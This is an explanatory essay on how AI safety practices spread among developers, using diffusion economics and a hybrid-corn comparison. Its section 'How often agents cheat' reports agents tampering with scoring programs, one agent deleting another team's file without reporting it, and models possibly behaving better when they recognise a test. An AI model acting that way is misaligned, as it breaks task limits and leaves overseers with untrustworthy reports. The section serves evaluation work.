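# Why safety techniques may spread slowly between AI developers, and what speeds them up

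## What does it mean for a safety technique to spread?

A safety technique is any method or routine that makes harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. Developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, differ widely in the techniques they use. Some techniques reach nearly every developer soon after they appear, while others still have few users years after publication. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technique over time among those who could use it, and they have studied it in farming, industry and medicine.

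When safety techniques spread slowly, avoidable AI incidents can happen. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a scientific meeting on priorities for AI safety research, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some employees of leading developers, wrote a consensus statement. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They asked for standards and policies that would narrow "the gap between the state of the art and the state of practice". In the technical chapters, the same contributors wrote more cautiously that established methods could "likely" have prevented "some" incidents. They gave no count, so the claim is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Even the more cautious claim raises the question of why a well-funded company would not use a known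 remedy.

### How developers build and protect a model

A developer first collects and filters a very large amount of text, images and other data, then pre-trains a model on it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. This produces a base model, which stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers called weights. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions and avoids certain outputs. The developer then builds the model into a product, often with filters that block harmful requests, and releases it. Under a closed release, users can reach the model only through the developer's own website or programming interface, so the developer can keep monitoring and changing it. Anyone can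 download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

An alignment method is a way of training, testing or monitoring a model so that it behaves as intended. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer typically trains a second model to predict those preferences, then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Over many rounds, the first model gives the preferred kind of answer more often.

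Security practices protect models, their weights and a developer's systems from theft, tampering or misuse. For instance, a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Weight files are very large, so a thief would then need a long time to copy them, and staff would have longer to notice. Customers can discover a badly aligned model by talking to it, but they have almost no way of seeing how well a developer guards its weights.

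### From invention to good use

An idea must go through four steps before it gives any protection. First, someone invents the technique and shows that it works, at least in an experiment. Second, the inventor discloses it in enough detail for others to copy. Third, a developer adopts it by using it, not just knowing about it or promising to use it. Fourth, the developer uses it well, which means on the right models, with enough care, and with someone able to act on the results.

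These are easy to confuse because outsiders mostly see what companies disclose in papers and policies, and much of the daily work inside a company is not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. The developers of those 25 may have tested them thoroughly or not at all. Companies' promises are also poor evidence of what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, cites a study which found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, with the weakest record on securing model weights.

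A safety technique can be published without being widely used, as one test for open-weight models shows. Before release, the developer deliberately retrains a copy of its own model for harm and measures how dangerous the result is. Anyone who downloads the weights could do the same, so the test addresses the main risk of releasing them. Researchers have described such tests in published papers, but the Singapore statement called the practice uncommon. It added that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously in this way, so some developers may be waiting, perhaps reasonably, for a better version.

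A developer can also adopt a technique without using it well. OpenAI tests its models before release, but in April 2025 its tests did not detect how strongly an update to GPT-4o flattered users and agreed with them, even affirming unhealthy behaviour. A survey that covered only whether OpenAI ran pre-release tests would have counted this as a success.

The steps do not always come in the same order. A developer can adopt its own invention without ever disclosing it, and it may have good reason to keep the details of a security practice from attackers. When a technique stays secret, rivals cannot copy it and outsiders cannot count how many developers use it.

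### Who pays and who gains

To explain why a firm passes up a useful technique, economists start with how the costs and benefits are divided. Appropriability is the share of a technique's benefits that its inventor or user can keep. For example, a hypothetical monitoring system costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm. Of that harm, $5 million would have fallen on the developer, in repairs and lost customers, and $45 million on other people. The developer keeps only a tenth of the benefit, so it loses $5 million by adopting the system, although society as a whole gains $40 million.

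An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Without the monitoring system, the $45 million of harm to other people is an externality. A spillover is a benefit to people who did not pay for it, such as the protection those people get once the developer installs the system. Knowledge also spills over if the developer publishes its design, because a rival can then copy it without repeating the research.

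A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, contrast public goods with goods that have only one of these properties. It is hard to stop people from fishing in the ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network can serve one more user without loss to the rest, but its operator can refuse access. The eradication of a disease has both properties. So does the published description of an alignment method, but the chips and staff time that a developer spends on running the method are ordinary private costs. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures, captures part of the benefit, and can hope to benefit from other companies' efforts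 instead.

### The diffusion curve

New techniques seldom spread at a steady pace. Use creeps upward at first, then accelerates, then levels off, so that a graph of use against time looks like a stretched letter S. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described the spread of hybrid seed across American farmland with a logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technique by time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Three features summarize the curve.

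The origin is the date when diffusion gets under way, which Griliches set at 10% use. If that means 10% of the ceiling, the formula puts the origin at t = (−2.2 − a)/b, so changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. For a safety technique, the time between disclosure and origin shows how long the method was available before even a few developers used it.

The ceiling, K, is the level at which use settles, and it can be well below 100%. For example, a filter that runs on a developer's own servers has no effect on copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Its ceiling therefore depends on how many developers keep their models closed, however good the filter is.

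The slope, b, sets the speed. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

and the left-hand side grows by exactly b each year. When use stands at 12% of the ceiling, the left-hand side is ln(12/88), or about −2. At 88% it is about +2. The climb from 12% to 88% therefore takes about 4/b years: four years if b is 1 per year, and eight if b is 0.5, the same figures that Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gave his readers.

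| Years before (−) or after (+) the halfway point | Share of ceiling, b = 1 | Share of ceiling, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 88% | 73% |
| +4 | 98% | 88% |

The difference between four years and eight is large in this industry. Suppose a technique had reached 12% of its ceiling when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. It would reach 88% in late 2026 with a slope of 1, but not until late 2030 with a slope of 0.5.

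Use of a technique grows at a yearly rate of bP(1 − P/K), where P is current use, K is the ceiling and b sets the speed of growth. Growth therefore needs both existing users and room to expand. With b = 1 and a ceiling of 100%, use rises at a rate of 9 percentage points a year when it stands at 10%, and 25 points a year when it stands at 50%. A slow start is thus normal and does not show that a technique will fail. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early figures, because curves that level off at 30% and at 100% can look almost identical in their first years.

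The formula describes diffusion without explaining it. Griliches called his curves a "summary device", and David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, objected that the original study never explained why farmers did not all switch at once. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield, another economist, offered a reason by assuming that news of a technique spreads by word of mouth from users to non-users, like an infection, which produces the same S-shaped curve. David preferred models in which everyone already knows about the technique and each firm adopts it once it is profitable for that firm. Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, later admitted that he had not been entirely happy with a curve that depended only on time, and had tried a version in which profitability determined the rate of adoption.

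Safety techniques may spread slowly between the largest AI companies because each developer would give up and gain different things by adopting them. The infection model, in which a technique spreads as developers learn about it, seems a weaker explanation. Researchers at these companies read the same papers, so ignorance can hardly account for a delay of several years.

### What to count

There are too few large AI developers to produce a smooth adoption curve like the one for American farms. A leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in 2025 only 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, which is a developer's policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do at set thresholds. Among 12 companies, each adopter adds about 8 percentage points, so adoption passes 12% with the second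 adopter and 88% with the eleventh. A single latecomer can therefore change the estimated slope a lot.

The companies also differ greatly in size, so how far a technique has spread depends on the measure. If OpenAI alone adopted a technique, its spread could be measured by OpenAI's share of computing power or of the public's chatbot use. For computing power, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers use, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* compares OpenAI with the whole world. For chatbot use, Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) counts visits to websites, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that includes apps.

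| What one counts | Diffusion if only OpenAI adopts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, out of 12 with a recent safety framework | 8% | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Computing power worldwide, end of 2025 | 10–15% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of five leading developers, end of 2025 | 28% | Epoch AI |
| Visits to generative AI websites, May 2026 | about 53% | Similarweb |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | EconoTimes |

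The same event thus counts as 8% diffusion or as more than 80%. Some of the entries are rough. The 28% is based on the middle of wide ranges, and Epoch AI could not say for certain whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind used more computing power. User shares also change quickly. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT had about 76% of website visits in June 2025 and about 53% eleven months later. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) put its share below half in June 2026. Measured by user share, a technique that only OpenAI used would have appeared to become less widespread over that year, even if no developer had changed its practice.

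The right measure depends on the harm. If a technique protects people talking to a chatbot, the best measure is the share of users whose chatbot has it. For the security of model weights, the number of companies using the technique is more informative, because a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one developer with poor defences. Any of these measures can overstate use within a company. Iowa farmers usually tried hybrid seed on a small part of their land first, so the share of farmers who had planted some was higher than the share of acreage planted with it. Similarly, a developer may apply a technique only to its best-known model.

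## How far and how fast have safety practices spread so far?

Four practices show how safety techniques have spread among AI developers since 2017: training on human preferences, publishing a safety framework, watermarking AI output and protecting model weights from theft. Some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Safety frameworks are public documents, so anyone can count them. Developers usually describe their training methods in technical reports, though often briefly. Only someone with the right detector can detect a watermark, and companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights.

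### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about four and a half years to go from a research paper to a commercial product. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which a person made in less than an hour.

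OpenAI then applied the method to text. In January 2022 it made models trained this way the default in its service for programmers. Long Ouyang and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

Other developers quickly followed OpenAI in training models on human feedback. Anthropic described its own version in April 2022, and DeepMind did so in September. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) reported using the method in March 2023, Meta in July, Alibaba in September, xAI in November, Mistral in December and DeepSeek in January 2024. Within two years of OpenAI's first commercial use, nine of today's best-known developers, including OpenAI, had reported using it.

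That count uses a loose definition. It would be lower if it included only developers that used the 2017 recipe, although the basic idea had reached all nine. Mistral and DeepSeek used direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in May 2023. This method uses the same kind of human comparisons as the 2017 recipe but adjusts the model directly, without a second model to predict people's preferences. xAI wrote only that it had tuned its model on feedback from people and from an earlier model.

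### Published safety frameworks

Under a safety framework, if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer must add certain protections before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The online wiki *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives the deadline as February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025. More than half of those 12 announced theirs in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

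Eight signatories had not kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were partial cases, as IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also gives a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

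METR's figure of 12 is the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covered nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments, still had no published framework. Neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which never signed. The total may have risen since METR's count, because laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to write a framework.

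These counts can understate what Chinese developers do. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent have published white papers or research on the security of AI systems. A Chinese industry alliance has also organised a joint safety commitment. Staff from all four companies contributed to the report, so it is not an independent source, and a security white paper need not include a threshold at which the company would stop. Still, a survey limited to documents in the format Anthropic introduced will miss some of this work.

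Publishing a framework is also a low bar, because the 12 documents differ in content. METR checked each one for nine elements.

| Element of a safety framework | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections for released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
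| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

METR recorded whether an element was present, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how much each company had committed to. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

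The two methods gave very different results on accountability. METR found it in all 12 frameworks. Stelling and colleagues looked for specific arrangements and gave eight companies a score of zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal management committee for AI risk. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

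Stelling and colleagues found that the median company was further behind the best existing provisions on governance than on analysing and evaluating risks. Governance rules might seem easier to copy than technical methods, since other industries have used risk committees and auditors for decades. But the combined best governance provisions would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%, a gap of 55 percentage points. The gap for analysing and evaluating risks was only 22 points, mainly because even the best provisions there were weak. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, and they scored written commitments without checking what the companies did.

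### Watermarks on AI output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognise AI output. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential design for watermarking text, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely candidates. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words to detect the watermark.

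An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector finds 130, that is more than four standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in roughly one text in 90,000. Short texts give much weaker evidence, and a thorough rewrite can destroy the pattern.

Google DeepMind was the first large developer to build watermarking widely into its products. It introduced SynthID, a watermark for images, in August 2023 and extended it to text in its Gemini app in May 2024. That October it released the code for the text version for others to use. Meta announced an invisible watermark for its image generator in December 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI began attaching a record of origin to the image files that ChatGPT produced, but a screenshot of the image does not keep that record. OpenAI had also built a text watermark, and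 in August 2024 it acknowledged that it was withholding it.

The best available count covers the 16 companies that made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. According to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, they averaged 48% on watermarking, with Google highest at 85% and six companies at zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study in which companies kept their promises best on marking the origin of content. This conflicts with *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which gives higher averages for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), at 62%, and for sharing safety research, at 71%. Either way, several companies that had promised to develop ways of marking AI content had shown no public sign of doing so.

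In 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed "strong watermark protection" among Google DeepMind's progress highlights but did not credit any of the other eight developers with it. Nearly three years after SynthID appeared, Google was still well known for watermarking, which had not become routine elsewhere.

### Protection of model weights

Companies have promised to protect model weights much more often than they have shown that they do. METR found a commitment to weight security in 11 of the 12 frameworks, all except that of the South Korean company Naver. But *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that the 16 companies with White House commitments scored an average of 17% on weight security, their lowest average in the five areas it lists. Eleven scored zero, and Anthropic scored highest, at 75%.

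A zero in that table means the company had shown no public evidence of the practice, so a company with excellent but secret defences would score zero. The 16 companies also include firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which are not known for training the most advanced models and may have less to protect. The low average is therefore good evidence that the companies disclose little, but only weak evidence that their security is poor.

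Outsiders cannot tell which developer adopted a defence first, because a developer may use one for years before mentioning it, or never mention it. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 tied stronger security to more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had adopted a higher level of protection, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Independent checks could settle the matter without revealing details to attackers, but few companies have promised them. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on outside vetting of how each company monitors its protections. OpenAI, which had committed to regular external assessments of its security, got the highest score at only 50%, and eight companies scored zero.

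### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's index combines many practices into a single grade for each developer. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the areas they knew best. F counts as 0 and A+ as 4.3, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

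| Developer | Overall score | Grade, Winter 2025 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D | F |
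| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight developers in both editions, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. If good practices were spreading from the leaders to the rest, the lower grades should be rising. But six months is a short period, and some of the decline may reflect a harder test, because the institute added two indicators on current harms, one for safety incidents and one for military use.

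The overall score does not show how the companies differed across the six areas. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic led the other five and regularly published the instructions it gives its models. Meta had extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers found no clear channel at Z.ai for employees to report safety concerns.

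A better safety framework does not guarantee better results in other areas. Meta earned a C− for its framework but a D− for current harms, an area that covers benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet each earned a C− for current harms.

The grades are expert judgements, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The seven reviewers included prominent critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Another group might have ranked the companies similarly but given them all higher marks.

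Disclosure affects the grades too. Only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, and answering it was one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices. It did not try to grade spending on weight security, because companies rarely publish that information.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could lose marks for disagreeing with that policy, whatever safety techniques it uses. This indicator alone cannot explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores,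 but it makes the index a less neutral measure of adoption.

### How often agents cheat

Another approach is to test the models directly instead of relying on paperwork. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

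Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, with repeated runs, and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
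| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The results partly agree with the institute's grades. OpenAI and Anthropic do well on both, and xAI does badly. Google DeepMind came third of nine in the index, but one of its models had the worst result in the cheating test.

Models from a single company can differ this much because developers train each one separately. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation than Gemini 4 and belongs to a line that Google designs to be fast and cheap. Between generations, a developer may fix training tasks that accidentally rewarded cheating, or spend more effort on its most prominent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A survey of which companies use a technique would miss such differences.

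Small differences in the table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which stretches almost from GPT-6.2 Sol's result to Gemini 4 Neon's. The ranking also depends on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in a test of whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

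A low rate of cheating can have several causes. The developer might have removed flawed tasks from training, penalised cheating when it occurred, or made the model good enough to finish the work honestly. Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's 0.8% is therefore consistent with either a new technique that no rival has or careful use of methods that everyone knows.

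The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured cheating in a different setting. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity puzzles with explicit rules, and counted attempts to break them, such as searching the internet for the answer. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment report") that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The automated monitor used to detect violations may have missed some, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates as lower bounds.

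In these tests, both Anthropic models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, the opposite of Gray Swan's ranking of the newest models. The results do not conflict, because the tasks and models were different, but they show the risk of judging a company by one test. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on the particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is. If so, the large gaps in Gray Swan's table probably reflect differences in technique, though the table does not show which techniques differ.

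### When developers weaken a promise

Developers can stop using a technique or weaken a promise, whereas the logistic curve assumes that use only rises towards its ceiling. The clearest example is the pledge to halt work on a model if the developer cannot make it safe enough. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made them depend on what competitors do.

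Anthropic had the longest record with safety frameworks, and other developers copied the idea from it within a few years. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third major version, which METR dates to February 2026, loosened a central commitment on pausing, and the institute has urged Anthropic to reverse that change.

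A simple count can miss a change like this, because a framework containing "we will pause" and one containing "we may pause if our competitors do" both include a condition for halting development. Some of the weakening may have happened before METR made its count.

Some revisions may be sensible. A developer that pauses alone could fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer, and early promises may have used thresholds that later proved badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time, but pointed out that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable correction from a retreat when companies do not publish a list of changes with reasons. They warned that if every company measures its own risk against its competitors', standards could fall across the industry.

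In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers apply only if several leading companies in both the United States and China stop at the same time, on terms that each can verify.

### How fast the fastest practices spread

Two of the four practices spread quickly enough to estimate a slope. Two of the nine developers had reported training on human preferences by April 2022, and eight had by December 2023. Assuming a ceiling of all nine, the slope b is about 2 per year, so the climb from 12% to 88% would take about two years. The number of Seoul signatories with safety frameworks rose from one of 20 in September 2023 to 12 in December 2025, which gives a slope of about 1.5 per year and a climb of just under three years.

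Both figures are rough, and the choice of companies makes adoption look faster than it was among developers generally. The nine developers are prominent today partly because they adopted methods that worked, while firms that fell behind are not counted. The 20 signatories had all promised to publish a framework. The ceiling for frameworks, meaning the number of companies that will ever publish one, is also a guess. If only two more signatories ever publish one, the ceiling is 14 and the slope rises to about 1.9, because the same 12 companies would then be a larger share of the eventual total.

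Even so, safety techniques do not always spread slowly. All nine developers adopted human preference training within two years of its first commercial use, after it had spent more than four years as a research method. Frameworks spread almost as fast among companies that had promised to write them, but these companies mostly did not copy each other's strongest provisions. One company clearly leads on watermarking, while several others have shown no progress. The public record on protecting model weights consists mainly of promises, so it can't be used to measure how fast those protections have spread.

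## What did property rights do for new techniques in farming?

Governments have counted crops, acres and farms for generations, so farming has a much longer record of new techniques than the AI industry does. Economists have used this record to study two kinds of property rights. A right over an invention, such as a patent on a seed, lets the inventor charge the people who use it. A right over land lets a farmer who adopts a technique keep the extra crop, whoever invented the technique. Both kinds can help techniques spread faster, but a patent also makes the technique more expensive to use.

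### Hybrid corn

In the 1920s most American farmers grew corn from seed saved from their own harvest. Breeders had little to sell, because a farmer who bought an improved variety once could grow his own supply from then on.

Hybrid corn changed that. To make it, breeders fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform "inbred" lines. Some crosses between two unrelated inbred lines grow far more vigorously than either parent. Inbred plants bear so little seed that the seed from a simple cross was too expensive to sell, but in 1918 Donald Jones solved this problem by crossing two of these hybrids with each other.

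Hybrid vigour fades in the next generation. Moscona (2026), in *Flowers of Invention*, explains why with a simplified example. If one parent has two copies of version A of a gene and the other has two copies of version a, every seed of the cross has one of each. When these plants breed among themselves, only half of their offspring do. If the vigour depended on 26 such genes, the chance that a saved seed had the whole combination would be 0.5 to the power of 26, or about one in 67 million. Farmers who wanted hybrid yields therefore had to buy new seed every year, even though no patent required it.

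Griliches, who used hybrid corn to study the S-shaped diffusion curve, estimated that hybrids yielded 15–20% more corn per acre. He found that seed producers entered the most profitable markets first. Jones made his breakthrough in Connecticut, but commercial production began in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region around Iowa and Illinois, where the market for seed was largest. Griliches explained when producers entered each area by how densely farmers there planted corn and how much it cost to develop and market seed for them. Farmers in some parts of Iowa were planting 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while those in some parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948.

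Much of that gap arose because suitable seed arrived late in the South, not because southern farmers were reluctant to use it. A hybrid bred for Iowa could do badly in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and plant diseases differed. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a new method of innovating". Varieties spread more easily from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have growing seasons of similar length.

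Public experiment stations did much of this local breeding. The stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and contributed more than the importance of corn in their states would suggest. This helps to explain why hybrids moved north faster than south. Most stations in the Southeast produced little of value until the mid-1940s, and private seed companies also faced obstacles there. Across the country, areas with denser corn acreage, where selling seed promised more profit, generally got hybrids earlier. The rank correlation between density and timing was 0.7, and it rose to 0.9 when Griliches left out the Southeast.

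Seed companies relied on public research too. The plant breeder Donald Duvick, quoted in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch 2011), thought the companies probably could not have succeeded in the early years without it, because none had enough inbred lines of its own. Government and company breeders exchanged ideas and seed freely. After 1937, when sales had taken off, the companies led the research and paid for it from their profits. The economist Petra Moser cites an estimate by Griliches that research on hybrid corn earned a return of around 40%. Hybrid corn was one of the great successes of farm research, so the typical project presumably earned less.

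Once farmers could buy good seed, they switched much faster in some areas than in others. The percentage gain was similar everywhere, so farmers with high yields gained the most bushels per acre. An improvement of 15% adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only 3 bushels to an acre that yields 20. Larger farms multiplied the difference. A farmer with 100 acres of corn on the better land would gain 750 bushels a year, while a farmer with 20 acres on the poorer land would gain 60 for the same effort of learning about the seed and testing it.

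Griliches found that yield per acre and acres of corn per farm explained much of the difference in how quickly areas adopted hybrid corn, and helped explain where adoption stopped. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, use had levelled off at 30–60% because hybrid seed was not profitable on the poorer land. Griliches warned that new techniques might widen the income gap between regions, since richer areas got them earlier and adopted them faster.

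### Did hybrid seed pay from the start?

Sutch disputes the claim that hybrid seed was clearly profitable when farmers first adopted it. In the Iowa field trials he used, volunteer farmers in 12 districts grew hybrids and ordinary varieties side by side. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids yielded 9.3% more on average, about half the advantage that Griliches had assumed. The average Iowa farmer harvested 38 bushels an acre, so he could expect fewer than four extra bushels an acre from hybrids.

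Those bushels did not cover the price of the seed. A bushel of hybrid seed cost about $6 during the Depression and planted three acres, or about $2 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1932, so a farmer needed more than six extra bushels an acre to break even. That break-even yield depends heavily on the very low price of corn. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents, 2.5 extra bushels would have paid for $2 of seed, although seed cost more then too.

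Sutch attributes the early sales largely to promotion. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the leading seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, became US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. His department devoted its widely distributed 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding, and promised corn yields up to 35% higher in one of its headlines. Pioneer's salesmen also offered hesitant farmers free seed for half of their corn land in return for half of any extra crop, so the company took on the risk that the seed would fail.

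During the drought of 1936, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa, according to the president of a company that sold them. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the next year. Sutch argues that the drought started a cycle in which higher sales paid for more research, which produced hybrids worth buying even in years of normal weather.

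The drought explanation works better for Iowa than for the rest of the country. Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrids tolerated heat better than ordinary corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but found no such advantage in other states. Sutch's own statistics also suggest that profit mattered a lot. He compared when hybrids reached 40% of corn acreage in 44 crop districts. He estimated that a district reached that level about seven months earlier if its 1936 harvest shortfall was 40 percentage points larger, and about two and a half years earlier if its normal yield was 10 bushels an acre higher. Drought and promotion may explain why the first farmers bought the seed, but the pattern across districts still looks much as Griliches described it.

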